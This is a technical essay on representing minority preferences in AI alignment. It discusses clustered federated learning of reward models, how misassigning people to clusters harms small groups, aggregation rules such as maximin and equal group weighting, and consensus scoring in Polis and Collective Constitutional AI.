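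Adding layers for the real groups did not significantly improve on the individual layers alone or on the random groups. For men, the score was 68.0 without group layers, 67.7 with the real groups and 67.6 with random groups. But Orlikowski and colleagues had at least 20 judgments from each person, so the experiment doesn't show that demographic information is useless for a new user. They also tested only one attribute at a time, and they expect groups to matter more when the comments are about the groups themselves.

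Later work supports the main finding. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) cites two 2025 studies, one by Orlikowski and colleagues and one by Sorensen and colleagues, which together indicate that people's past judgments or stated values predict their ratings better than demographic labels do.

In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) had three language models label texts for toxicity, offensiveness and politeness, then checked how often the labels matched those of individual annotators. The predicted rate of agreement was between 46% and 55% for every gender, race and education group. The models agreed more with white annotators on offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white annotators in one of the toxicity datasets. How much annotators disagreed with each other about a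 text predicted their agreement with the models far better than the annotators' gender, race or education did.

Brown and colleagues conclude that underrepresenting particular groups isn't a substantial concern, but their categories may be too broad to support this, because they put all non-white annotators in one group. When Occhipinti and colleagues analysed politeness ratings from the same source, Black annotators rated emails as more polite than average and Asian annotators rated them as less polite, by almost the same amount. Combining the two groups would largely cancel out these differences.

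### When a model acts on the label

A developer who has no feedback from a person might tell a language model the person's demographic group and ask it to judge as that person would. Occhipinti and colleagues tested this with 23 openly available models and 43,402 judgments by 971 people. The table shows how far each group's average rating was from the overall human average. It also shows how much instruction-tuned models (those given extra training to follow requests) changed their ratings when told to answer as a member of that group. Ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so one step on the original five-point scale is 0.25.

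| Group | Offensiveness: people | Offensiveness: models | Politeness: people | Politeness: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.001 | +0.051 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 | +0.005 | +0.020 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 | +0.001 | +0.009 |

The differences between groups of human annotators are small. The largest, for Black annotators on offensiveness, is about a fifth of a step on the rating scale. The models produced too large a difference there, produced one for women that barely exists among the human annotators, and shifted politeness ratings for Asian annotators in the wrong direction.

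Occhipinti and colleagues also compared the full spread of each model's ratings with the group's. On offensiveness, telling instruction-tuned models that the annotator was Black made the match worse, equivalent to moving 30% of the ratings one step further away. Across all three tasks, such labels helped for white people and men and hurt for Black people, Asian people and women. They also helped for people with only a high-school education and hurt for those with graduate degrees, so the pattern isn't simply that majorities gain and minorities lose. For models without instruction tuning, the labels improved the match for every group.

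Each text had only about six judgments, so a group's spread of ratings for one text often came from very few people. This adds noise, but it affects the comparisons with and without a label alike. The result shows that a model can misrepresent a group's views, not that the group has no distinctive views. It also shows that a developer who wants to serve a minority may do worse by naming the group than by leaving the label out.

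Declared groups are still useful for audits like the one by Li, Fang and colleagues, but finding a difference between groups isn't a reason to give every member the group's average model.

### When a cluster deserves to be treated as a group

Most clustering algorithms return as many clusters as the developer asks for, so their output alone isn't evidence that groups exist. If people's liking for detail is spread evenly from 0 to 100, an algorithm asked for three clusters might divide them at 33 and 67. With one model per cluster, people at 32 and 34 get different models despite wanting nearly the same thing, while people at 1 and 32 share one. Three models would probably still serve these people better than one. But that wouldn't justify treating the clusters as communities with views of their own, or giving one of them extra weight as a neglected minority.

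A convincing test would cluster people by their answers to one set of questions and check whether members of each cluster also agree on different questions. This would help distinguish the population with a minority of 25 from the one with a minority of 12, which repeating a single question can't do. The researchers would also offer a "no preference" option and ask some people to explain their choices, in case the clusters reflect different readings of the instructions.

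They would then return to the same people after a few months, keep everyone in their original clusters, and use each cluster's original model to predict the new choices. The model should predict better than a pooled model and better than models for random groups of the same sizes, the control that Orlikowski and colleagues used. Comparing it with models fitted to each person would show how much the cluster leaves out. If the personal models were much more accurate, the cluster might still be a sensible starting point for new users, but it would describe its members' preferences poorly.

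The amount of evidence a developer needs should depend on what the cluster is for. If users can switch freely between a brief and a detailed model, a badly drawn cluster does little harm. Maximin training requires much stronger evidence, because a cluster produced by chance could lower the quality of everyone else's answers. The kidney study has the repeated data that such a test requires, though only over two weeks. But Keswani and colleagues grouped participants by how consistent they were, not by what they preferred.

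## How distinct and how large groups must be for clustering to work

Even groups with lasting preferences can be hard to find. Suppose the 20 people who want caveats will still want them next year. To give them their own model without asking who they are, a developer has to put most of them in one cluster and keep most of the other 80 out, using only a limited number of comparisons from each person.

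### What IFCA's theorem requires

Ghosh and colleagues proved when this works for IFCA, in which each client repeatedly picks whichever of several models fits its data best. Their proof represents each group by the parameters of the model that would serve it best. The result depends mainly on four things:

- Δ, the distance between the best models of the two most similar groups
- p, the smallest group's share of the clients
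- n′, the number of data points each client uses per step
- how close the starting models are to the groups' best models.

In the simplest case the models are linear, with d parameters, and the data contains random noise of size σ. If every model starts within Δ/4 of its group's best model and there is enough data, then after one more round, with high probability,

new distance ≤ ½ × old distance + c₁(σ/p)√(d/(mn′)) + c₂ exp(−c₃n′(ρ/(ρ + 1))²).

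Here m is the number of clients, ρ is Δ²/σ², and the proof does not specify the constants c₁, c₂ and c₃. Each round halves the distance to the best model until the last two terms dominate. The middle term is sampling error. It would be √p times as large if the developer already knew the groups, so for a group of 20%, not knowing them makes this term about 2.2 times as large. The last term comes from clients that pick the wrong model, and it shrinks exponentially as each client supplies more data.

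A second theorem covers any strongly convex loss, meaning one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Leaving out constants and some logarithms, it requires

- starting distance ≤ ¼√(λ/L) × Δ
- n′ ≥ kη²/(λ²Δ⁴)
- Δ ≥ n′^(−1/5)
- p ≥ log(mn′)/m,

where λ and L are the bowl's smallest and largest curvature, k is the number of groups and η² is the variance of the loss. If the bowl curves 100 times more sharply in one direction than in another, the starting models must be within Δ/40 of the right ones. Similar groups need far more data. Under the condition on Δ, halving the distance between two groups raises the amount needed from each client 32-fold. These conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, so IFCA may succeed with less.

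The condition on p sets a minimum number of people rather than a minimum share, so it is milder than it looks. With n′ = 5, going from 100 clients to 10,000 raises that minimum by only about 75%. But if the group of 20 stayed the same size during that growth, the guarantee would become much weaker, because the main term in the bound on their model's error would grow more than 10,000 times larger. This weakening is a limit of the proof, since the model for a correctly sorted cluster doesn't depend on how many other people there are.

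Small groups also need more rounds, in inverse proportion to p. This is partly because the theorem covers a version of IFCA in which the server divides each cluster's updates by the total number of clients, so the model for a group with 20% of clients takes steps a fifth of the normal size. Averaging the models within each cluster avoids this shrinkage, but the theorem doesn't cover that version.

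### Where preference data falls short

Preference data probably breaks several of these conditions. The proof assumes that all clients in a group draw their data from the same distribution, so they would need to have the same mix of questions as well as the same preferences. It also assumes fresh data at every step, with separate portions for picking a model and for training it. Over ten rounds, someone with 100 comparisons would have five per round for each purpose. Ghosh and colleagues needed fresh data only for the proof and reused data in their experiments.

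Neural networks don't have bowl-shaped losses, and even a simple Bradley–Terry model can fail this condition. If the 80 always choose x, every increase in x's lead lowers the training penalty, so there is no best lead and no finite distance between that group and the others. A good starting point is the hardest condition to meet deliberately, because a developer who could place the starting models correctly would already know roughly what each group wants.

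IFCA sometimes works from random starting models. In simulations with linear models, it succeeded more often when the groups were further apart, or when there were more clients or more data per client. But Ghosh and colleagues counted a trial as a success if any of ten random starts came close to the true parameters, and a developer with real users has no true parameters to check against. The simulated groups were also all equal in size, so the results don't show how small a group can be for IFCA to work.

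Image tests by Ghosh and colleagues show the benefit of grouping when clients have little data. Each of four groups of clients had handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. With 50 images per client, IFCA scored 94.2%, a single model for everyone scored 86.7%, and models trained on one client's images scored 63.3%. With 200 images per client, the scores were 95.3%, 89.7% and 80.1%. But it is much easier to group clients whose images are rotated by 90 degrees than people who mildly prefer answers with caveats, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that clustering may not suit data without a clear cluster structure.

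### Starting without a good guess

SR-FCA (Successive Refine Federated Clustering Algorithm) needs neither good starting models nor a known number of clusters. Harshvardhan, Ghosh and Mazumdar (2022), in *An Improved Algorithm for Clustered Federated Learning*, designed it to build clusters from individual clients:

1. Each client trains a model on its own data.
2. The server links clients whose models are closer than a chosen threshold, forms clusters from the links, and keeps those with at least t members.
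3. Each cluster trains a shared model. The server discards extreme values before averaging, so a few misplaced clients have little influence.
4. Clients move to the cluster whose model is nearest, and the server merges clusters with similar models.

The last two steps then repeat, though the experiments needed at most two repetitions. SR-FCA assumes only that members of a cluster have similar best models, which is more realistic for people than the identical ones IFCA's theorem requires.

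However, SR-FCA has a weaker guarantee than IFCA. Its error falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the amount of data per client, while IFCA's falls in proportion to 1/n after a good start. Halving the error therefore takes four times as much data with SR-FCA, compared with twice as much with IFCA.

The first step also relies on each client's own data, and most people have little. Harshvardhan and colleagues bound the initial clustering error by a quantity proportional to md × exp(−n/√d). Ignoring constants, with 100clients and a model with a million parameters, each person would need about 18,000 comparisons before this bound fell below one. SR-FCA may work with far fewer comparisons, but the theorem wouldn't explain why.

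Harshvardhan and colleagues also claim that groups need to be only about 1/n apart, where n is the number of comparisons per person. This seems too optimistic. With 100 comparisons per person, it would roughly mean telling a group that prefers x 51% of the time from one that prefers it 50% of the time. Even with perfect models of both groups, 100 choices are too few to reliably tell which group a person belongs to.

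For neural networks, SR-FCA measures how similar two clients are by testing each client's model on the other's data. Two people would count as similar if each person's reward model predicted the other's choices. This is a sensible measure of shared taste, but it requires comparing every pair of clients, which means 4,950 pairs for 100 clients and about 50 million for 10,000. On real image and text datasets, SR-FCA beat IFCA by around 4%.

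The developer now chooses the threshold and the minimum cluster size, t, instead of the number of clusters. If t is 25, a group of 20 can't form its own cluster, however distinct its preferences. Its members join the nearest remaining cluster, where the third step may discard their updates as extreme.

### How many comparisons it takes to place one person

Suppose training has already produced an accurate model for each of two groups. Only contested pairs, on which the two groups lean in opposite directions, help assign a new client to a cluster. If the models are equally confident, the client's loss is lower under the model that agrees with more of the client's choices on those pairs. The table shows how often choosing the model with the lower loss puts a client in the wrong cluster or produces a tie.

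| Client sides with own group | Ten pairs: wrong | Ten pairs: tied | Fifty pairs: wrong | Fifty pairs: tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 17% | 20% | 6% | 4% |
| 70% of the time | 5% | 10% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 90% of the time | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

People with strong, consistent tastes are easy to assign to the right group. It takes about 200 contested pairs to assign someone who sides with their group only 55% of the time as accurately as 50 pairs would for someone who does so 60% of the time.

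The groups may disagree on only a small share of the pairs a person judges. If they disagree on one pair in five, a person must judge 250 pairs to cover 50 contested ones. The other 200 can make the choice less reliable, because real models also differ in how well they identify answers that both groups like.

This helps explain why FedGD, which finds groups so that it can sample them evenly, recovered all four simulated groups. Kim and colleagues set aside 50 comparisons per person for finding the groups, and any two groups disagreed on at least half of them. They also set aside 50 for each real annotator of Reddit summaries. In the original study, two annotators disagreed on 28% of pairs of summaries, so two people would differ on only about 14 of 50 comparisons, some of them by chance.

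### Why mistakes fall hardest on small groups

Suppose 20 of 100 people belong to a minority group, and everyone has a 10% chance of being put in the wrong cluster. On average, the minority's cluster would contain 18 of its own members and eight people from the majority, so outsiders would make up 31% of it. The majority's cluster would contain 72 of its own members and two outsiders, who would make up 3%.

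If minority members choose x 10% of the time and majority members choose it 90% of the time, the minority's model learns a rate of 35% instead of 10%, while the majority's model learns 88% instead of 90%. The same error rate distorts the minority's model far more because the majority has four times as many people who can be misassigned.

Outsiders outnumber members in the minority's cluster whenever the minority's share of the population is below the error rate. With a minority of 5% and an error rate of 10%, outsiders make up 68% of the cluster, and the minority's separate model gives x, the majority's answer.

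Ten contested pairs aren't enough to protect even the minority of 20 if people side with their own group only 60% of the time. With a coin toss to settle ties, 27% of people go to the wrong cluster, so the minority's cluster ends up with about 15 members and 21 outsiders. Repeating the sorting doesn't help, because the errors come from each person's small sample, not from poor models. SR-FCA's trimming wouldn't help either, since it requires initial clusters with fewer outsiders than members.

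A more cautious developer could move people out of the general model only if they side with the minority on at least eight of ten contested pairs. This would select about three of the 20 minority members and one member of the majority. The cluster would be purer, but it would leave out about 17 of the people it was meant for.

A cluster also looks purer than it is when judged by the same comparisons used to sort people into it. Outsiders end up in the minority's cluster because their recorded choices happen to resemble the minority's. Testing the model on comparisons not used for sorting would show that many of these outsiders usually prefer x.

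### The wrong number of clusters

In his dissertation, Kim trained one model per cluster on the simulated people, who formed four equal groups. With four clusters, the algorithm recovered the groups exactly and gave the best accuracy. With three, it merged whole groups, including those who liked elementary, sober answers and those who liked PhD-level, sober ones. With five, it mostly split the group that liked PhD-level, sober answers, which left its members less data to share. For the real annotators, three clusters did best among the options, but this doesn't show that the annotators form three groups, because limited data also favours fewer clusters.

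Kim and colleagues later tested several methods on the simulation with groups of 15, 15, five and five. FedGD uses its clusters only for sampling. Their version of FedBiscuit gives each person a cluster's model, and Soft-FL gives each person a weighted blend of all the cluster models. The table shows accuracy after local adaptation.

| Method | Two clusters | Three clusters | Four clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
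| FedGD, ten local steps | 91.00% | 92.80% | 92.35% |
| FedGD, 80 local steps | 93.50% | 93.65% | 93.75% |
| FedBiscuit, 80 local steps | 73.50% | 76.95% | 80.80% |
| Soft-FL, 80 local steps | 84.45% | 86.30% | 86.20% |

With two clusters, FedGD separated the 30 people who liked elementary answers from the ten who liked PhD-level answers. Each cluster was evenly split on humour, so sampling the clusters equally balanced preferences on both answer level and humour, although neither cluster was a true group. Everyone could then adapt the shared model to their own taste in humour.

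The same two clusters would be much worse for serving people directly. Each cluster's model could learn which educational level its members liked but would be right about humour only half the time, so its accuracy before adaptation could be no higher than about 75%. FedBiscuit's results fit this explanation but aren't a clean test of it. Its clusters have to be equal in size, so even four clusters couldn't match groups of 15 and five.

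FedGD is less robust than it appears in the table, because a rough partition helps only if it separates the majority from the minority. Dividing the 40 people by humour would have produced two clusters, each with 15 people who liked elementary answers and five who liked PhD-level ones. Sampling those clusters equally would have left people with PhD-level tastes at 25% of the sample, the same share as without clustering.

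Dividing people by humour would also have been better for direct service, because the two models could have been right about humour every time and about educational level 75% of the time, for an average of 87.5%. An algorithm that optimised only average fit would therefore have divided people by humour, which doesn't help the smaller groups. FedGD happened to find the partition that does help them, but the merger in Kim's earlier experiment grouped people with opposite tastes in educational level.

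The balance doesn't have to be exact. With three clusters, FedGD merged only the two groups that liked PhD-level answers, so together they supplied about a third of the total training weight, which was enough to reach 92.80%.

For the real annotators, FedGD's accuracy stayed between 64.4% and 64.8% with two, three or four clusters. FedBiscuit's accuracy fell from 58.9% with two clusters to 57.1% with four, though with 1,700 test comparisons, that drop could be due to chance. There is no sign that using more clusters served these annotators better.

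### People who fit more than one group

Someone can agree with the 20 about caveats and with the majority about everything else. Assigning each person to one cluster forces a choice between those preferences. Soft membership combines several clusters for each person, weighting each cluster by how well it fits them.

It can also represent uncertainty about which group someone belongs to. Suppose a person sides with the minority on six of ten contested pairs, and members of each group side with their own group 60% of the time. If the groups were equal in size, this person would have a 69% probability of belonging to the minority. With an 80–20 split, the probability is only 36%, because the majority has four times as many members who could have made those choices by chance. The person would have to side with the minority on at least seven of the ten pairs for the probability to exceed 50%.

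Taking group size into account makes the estimates more accurate on average, but it pulls people with minority tastes towards the majority's model. Ignoring group size puts more people from other groups in the minority's cluster. Collecting more comparisons from each person reduces both problems.

Soft-FL sets the weights more crudely, dividing each cluster model's accuracy on a person's held-back comparisons by the sum of all the models' accuracies. Suppose the model for the person's own group is 92% accurate, the models for two groups that share one of the person's two tastes are each 50% accurate, and the model for the opposite group is 8% accurate. The person's own group's model then gets a weight of only 46%, so more than half of the blend comes from models trained for other people. The same weights determine how much the person's data influences each model, which makes the models more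 alike.

This may be why Soft-FL did worse than FedGD in every test. For the real annotators, adaptation lowered its accuracy from 60.9% to 57.0%. Sharper weights might work better, so the results are weak evidence against soft membership in general. Harshvardhan and colleagues mention another version, by Ruan and Joe-Wong, in which one client's data points can belong to different clusters. That seems a better match for someone whose tastes vary by subject.

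A developer can also skip grouping and find useful training partners for each person. In *Your Data, My Model* (Abdurakhmanova, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024), a device tests how much its own predictions would improve after one training step on another device's data. It tries this with a few randomly chosen devices, takes the step that helps most and repeats the process. The partners can change each time, so nobody needs a permanent group label.

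People with unusual tastes have fewer potential partners. If one of the 20 people who like caveats tests five of the other 99 at random, there is a 34% chance that none of the five shares that taste. The published algorithm takes the best available step even if every option makes the predictions worse, so a developer would need to let the device reject every option. Abdurakhmanova and colleagues tested the method on two equally large artificial groups, so neither group was short of potential partners.

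### Preferences that change after the groups are fixed

FedGD fixes its groups halfway through training. In the simulation with unequal groups, people stopped changing clusters by round 100, but with equal groups some kept moving until round 140. The main experiments fixed the groups at round 200, well after the changes had stopped in both simulations. A 200-round run would have fixed them at round 100, before the equal groups had settled.

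Those moves came from noisy sorting, because the simulated people never changed their minds, but real people might. Suppose that over a year, four of the 20 people who want caveats stop wanting them and four of the other 80 start. The overall split would still be 80–20, but 20% of the minority's cluster would now have the wrong model, compared with 5% of the majority's.

Changes in people's tastes are less of a problem for FedGD than for methods that give each cluster its own model, because someone whose taste changes can adapt the shared model again. IFCA's clients can switch to a different cluster's model, as long as the server keeps sending them all the models.

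Old comparisons can delay such a move. Suppose someone judged 40 contested pairs before changing sides and has judged ten since, siding 60% of the time with the group they belonged to at that point. On average, 28 of the 50 choices still favour the old group. Discarding the old choices would leave only ten, and the error rate would return to 27%. A developer has to trade responsiveness against accuracy, and the right balance depends on how fast people's preferences change. The available retests cover too short a period to establish that.

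Neither Ghosh and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues changed anyone's preferences during their experiments. A simple test would be to switch some simulated clients to another group halfway through training and measure how long each method takes to serve them properly, reporting results for small groups separately.

### Whether the same clusters return

Clustering can also give different results when only the random starting point changes. Isaksson, Cöster and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Clustered Federated Learning in Non-IID Wireless Networks*, measured how much accuracy varied between runs when base stations learned to choose the best radio beam. Accuracy varied by 7.37 percentage points for IFCA and by as little as 1.06 for a version that picks models at random, favoring those that fit better.

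This remedy may not suit preference data, where the wrong model often fits almost as well as the right one. For someone who sides with their group 60% of the time, the loss would be about 0.67 with the right model and 0.75 with the wrong one. If models were selected with probability inversely proportional to loss, this person would get the right one only 53% of the time. If this continued throughout training, outsiders would outnumber the minority in its own cluster.

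Isaksson and colleagues also tried sorting clients by their input data before training, but they warn that this can lock clients into poor clusters. With preference data, this method would group people by the questions they asked, so it could not distinguish two people who chose opposite answers to the same questions.

Accuracy can stay steady across runs even if the people in each group change. Kim and colleagues report their main comparison from a single random seed, so it doesn't show whether the real annotators would form the same groups again. A developer could check this by repeating the clustering and counting how many pairs of people are either together in both runs or apart in both.

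This count can be high even when clustering fails to find a small group. If 100 people are correctly divided into groups of 80 and 20, a run that put everyone in one cluster would miss the minority completely but still agree with the correct division on 68% of pairs. Two unrelated 80/20 divisions would agree on about 56% of pairs by chance. Reporting how often members of each small cluster stay together would be more informative.

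### What each method needs

The table compares what each method requires. "Stable" means that people's preferences must stay the same for as long as the developer relies on the groups or models.

| Method | Known groups? | Stable groups? | Correct number? | Minimum size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | No | No, only a stable overall split | No | None, but small groups can lose every contested pair |
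| Maximin, declared groups | Yes | Yes | Set by the declared groups | Enough comparisons for an accurate reward model |
| Maximin, latent groups | No | Yes | Yes | Enough comparisons, and a share above the misassignment rate |
| IFCA | No | Yes, unless clients can keep switching | Yes | A share above the misassignment rate |
| Splitting by update direction | No | Yes | No, but the developer sets a threshold for splitting | No fixed number, but each client needs enough data |
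| SR-FCA | No | Yes | No, but the developer sets a distance threshold | Set by the developer |
| FedBiscuit | No | Yes | Yes | About one cluster's worth of clients |
| FedGD | No | During training; individual tastes must last afterwards | Roughly, if the clusters separate the unequal sides | Large enough for the clusters to detect |
| FedAvg with local adaptation | No | No, but individual tastes must last | No | None, but outnumbered tastes need longer training |
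| Calibrated ensemble | No | No, only a stable overall split | No | Large enough to affect the calibration error |

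## Who draws the group boundaries and how much each group counts

Even a developer who knows exactly what everyone wants and which groups they belong to must decide how much each group counts. Halpern and colleagues describe a choice between an answer worth 2 to everybody and an answer worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, so preferring the first is a judgement about what people are owed.

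### Four rules applied to the same scores

In the running example, 80 people want direct answers and 20 want caveats. Suppose 50 of the 80 want a short answer and the other 30 want a detailed one. The table shows how each group scores three answers from 0 to 1, assuming the groups' scores are comparable. The last row is a mixture that gives each group's favourite in proportion to the group's size, so the short answer appears 50% of the time, the detailed one 30% and the cautious one 20%. Bold marks the highest value for a single answer in each of the last three columns.

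| Answer | The 50 | The 30 | The 20 | Average over people | Average over groups | Lowest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | **0.62** | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Detailed | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.58 | **0.57** | 0.30 |
| Cautious | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.53 | **0.40** |
| Proportional mixture | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.30 |

Weighting by people selects the short answer. The best argument for it is that everyone counts the same, whatever their group. But the 20 score only 0.10, and they could lose in the same way on every other question.

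Weighting groups equally selects the detailed answer. This makes sense when group sizes mostly reflect who was easy to recruit, or when the groups are communities, such as countries, that each have a claim to be heard as a group. But it gives each member of the group of 20 two and a half times as much influence as each member of the group of 50.

Maximin selects the cautious answer, on the grounds that the people worst served have the strongest claim to something better. Compared with the short answer, the 20 gain 0.70 points each, while the 50 lose 0.50 each and the 30 lose 0.10 each. The losses total 28 points, twice the 14 points gained.

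The proportional mixture includes every group and gives none more than its share. It has the general drawbacks of sampling, and here the 20 get an answer they don't want four times out of five.

If the earlier compromise sets the minimum score for every group at 0.30, it selects the detailed answer, which lowers the average by only 0.04 and triples the score of the 20. That seems a better trade-off than maximin offers here, but the result still depends on which groups the developer recognises, because the minimum applies to groups.

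### How boundaries become a source of power

Weighting by people gives the same result wherever the boundaries fall, because dividing a group doesn't create more people. But when groups are weighted equally, a developer who splits one of three groups in two raises its members' combined weight from a third to a half. The next table shows the average over groups for four ways of dividing the same 100 people. Their opinions never change, and both halves of a split group have the same scores.

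| Groups recognised | Short | Detailed | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 30 and 20 | 0.50 | **0.57** | 0.53 |
| 25, 25, 30 and 20 | **0.60** | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 50, 30, 10 and 10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | **0.60** |
| 80 and 20 | 0.43 | 0.48 | **0.60** |

Any of the three answers can win, depending on who draws up the list of groups. The 20 can make their answer win by splitting into two groups, or by persuading the developer to count the other 80 as one. This problem already arises in practice, since Srewa and colleagues gave each country one client in their federated experiments, regardless of its population.

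Splitting a group into identical halves has no effect under maximin, because the lowest score stays the same, but recognising a dissatisfied subgroup as a separate group can change the result. Suppose five of the 50 detest caveats and score the cautious answer at 0.05 and the detailed one at 0.60. As long as they count only as part of the 50, their low scores for the cautious answer are averaged into the group's 0.40. If the developer recognises them as a separate group, the cautious answer's lowest score drops to 0.05 and maximin switches to the detailed answer, so the 20 lose 0.50 each. This would happen even if the subgroup were a single person.

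Boundaries also affect the proportional rule, though less. If the developer merges the 50 and the 30, the merged group's favourite is the short answer, which now appears 80% of the time. The detailed answer no longer appears, and the average score of the 30 falls from 0.60 to 0.48. The rule avoids this problem only if the developer treats each person as a group of one.

### Duplicated answers and duplicated groups

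Near-copies of an answer can also change a result, as when four wordings of answer y lifted the compromise, z, above x. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that standard reward learning has this weakness and proposes a correction. The method places answers in a space where similar ones lie close together. Each answer's weight is the share of the space nearer to it than to any other answer, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights.

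If x, y and z each occupied a third of the space, the four wordings of y would share y's third. The average win rate of z would fall from 84% back to 60%, and x would lead again with 80%. In a test where language models judged answers to a single prompt, adding near-copies changed the standard reward model significantly more than the corrected one. The guarantee assumes that people judge neighbouring answers almost alike, so it depends on a good measure of similarity. Two answers that differ only by the word "not" might lie close together even though people judge them very differently.

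Applying the same correction to people would be a mistake. Four wordings of one answer contain one idea, so counting them once loses little, but four people with the same taste should each count. The closest human equivalent of a cloned answer is one person with ten accounts. If a developer gave less weight to people who resemble many others, the 80 and the 20 could end up with equal influence, as they would under equal group weighting. When groups are duplicated, the developer should count the people in them, so that splitting a group on paper doesn't increase its influence.

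### Group-aware consensus

Polis is an online platform where people write short statements about an issue and vote on one another's. To find statements with support on all sides, it uses a score called group-aware consensus, which Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, defined. The software places participants on a two-dimensional map according to their votes, sorts them into clusters, and multiplies the clusters' agreement rates:

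score = P(agree in group 1) × P(agree in group 2) × … × P(agree in group k).

In a population split 80–20, a statement that 90% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller group support has 76% support overall, but it scores only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A statement that 65% of each group supports scores 0.42, although fewer people agree with it. *Group Informed Consensus*, an explanation from the Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, acknowledges that one small, united group can keep a statement's score low even if everyone else supports it, and presents this as protection against a tyranny of the majority.

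The score can favour small groups more than its users might expect. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a statement supported by 60 people across groups of 70 and 30. If 60% of each group agrees, the score is 0.36. If all 30 people in the smaller group agree but only 30 of the 70 do, the score rises to 0.43, even though most of the larger group doesn't support the statement. Remesh, a similar platform, uses the lowest agreement rate of any group instead of the product, so it scores the even split higher.

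Multiplication also makes the score depend on where the group boundaries are drawn. A statement with 90% support in one group and 60% in another scores 0.54, ahead of one with 70% and 75%, which scores 0.53. If the developer splits the second group into two halves with the same support rates, the scores become 0.32 and 0.39, and the second statement ranks higher.

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) used this score to write principles for a language model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project collaborated on the project. It built on Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model evaluates answers against a written list of principles, or "constitution". The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, who contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderation reduced the statements to 275, and Polis sorted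 the participants into two clusters, one nearly twice as large as the other.

The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cut-off score at 0.723. Since no agreement rate can exceed 100%, every statement that passed had at least an estimated 72% support in both clusters. That standard is demanding, but the researchers based it on the length of another document rather than on a view about how much agreement a minority is owed.

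The process favours statements that almost nobody minds and leaves out the questions on which groups disagree most. Anthropic's blog post about the project, *Collective Constitutional AI*, lists two of the rejected statements, one putting the common good before individual rights and the other putting individual liberty before collective welfare. Neither cluster could impose its view on the other, but neither got what it wanted, and the model still has to answer questions on the subject. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between conflicting principles to the model.

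The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. However, its survey answers were two to three percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum, which the researchers attribute to the model declining more often to give an opinion. They didn't test whether either cluster preferred the public's model.

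*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is still a form of majority rule, because the principles that most participants choose govern everyone. The objection holds for any minority that the clustering doesn't separate, but it doesn't quite apply to the two clusters, since either could block a statement. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people oppose a statement that everyone else supports. If they are spread evenly across both clusters, the score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the statement passes. If they form a third cluster, the score is zero.

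The researchers also had to decide who belonged to the public. They excluded people who showed no familiarity with generative AI, because participants in pilot tests without this filter were often confused. The survey company didn't record race, so the sample couldn't be balanced by race. Participants had no vote on these choices, though the researchers disclosed them, which makes them easier to criticise.

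Blair and colleagues propose using every statement to divide the population into people who approve of it and people who don't, instead of relying on a single fixed set of groups. To score a statement, they measure its support on both sides of each of these divisions and take the average. In one version, a statement scores highly if pairs of its supporters disagree about many other statements. In tests on French presidential elections and Polis discussions, their scores were significantly more robust to missing votes than the Polis score.

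This gives smaller divisions a chance to count, but it shifts some power from whoever draws the clusters to whoever writes the statements. Each statement counts equally in the average, so submitting the same idea in ten wordings gives one division ten times the weight. This is the clone problem again, and here removing duplicates seems right. Anthropic also removed duplicates from its list of principles, but wasn't sure whether it should have, because keeping them might have represented majority opinion better. The votes already record how many people support an idea, but not how many cared enough to write it down.

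### Whom to ask for more feedback

A developer also gives some people more influence by asking them more questions. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, make this choice explicit. In their setting, a language model predicts each person's preferences, and the developer can afford to replace only some of these predictions with the person's real choices. Their method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), repeatedly picks the comparison with the highest value of roughly

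expected correction × group weight × (current quality + 0.5)^(ρ − 1).

Current quality is one minus the average squared error in the labels for that person. The developer chooses the group weight and ρ. When ρ is 1, only the expected correction and the group weight matter. Lower values of ρ give priority to people whose labels are poor. At ρ = −5, the researchers' main setting, someone whose quality is 77% gets about 1.8 times the priority of someone whose quality is 90%.

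The researchers tested WAPA on simulated people and on survey data. They randomly chose a tenth of the people as a target group and obtained real labels for 20% of the comparisons. The table shows label quality for simulated people from Africa, measured before any language model was trained on the labels.

| Labels | Everyone | Worst-represented tenth | Target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI predictions only | 81.9% | 77.1% | 81.0% |
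| 20% real labels, chosen at random | 85.5% | 81.8% | 84.9% |
| WAPA, no special priorities | 90.4% | 87.5% | 90.4% |
| WAPA, double weight for target group, ρ = −5 | 90.2% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

Choosing the comparisons well helped everyone, while the priorities mainly shifted quality from other groups to the target group. Doubling the target group's weight without lowering ρ had a much more extreme effect, giving that group more than a third of the questions although it made up only a tenth of the people.

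Ding and colleagues then trained language models on the labels. With the priorities in the table's last row, WAPA achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement that real labels for every comparison would have brought. But changing the priorities barely affected the trained models. In the two collections where the researchers compared four settings, no measure varied by more than 0.13 percentage points for people in the training data. By comparison, WAPA beat random selection by at least 0.37 points.

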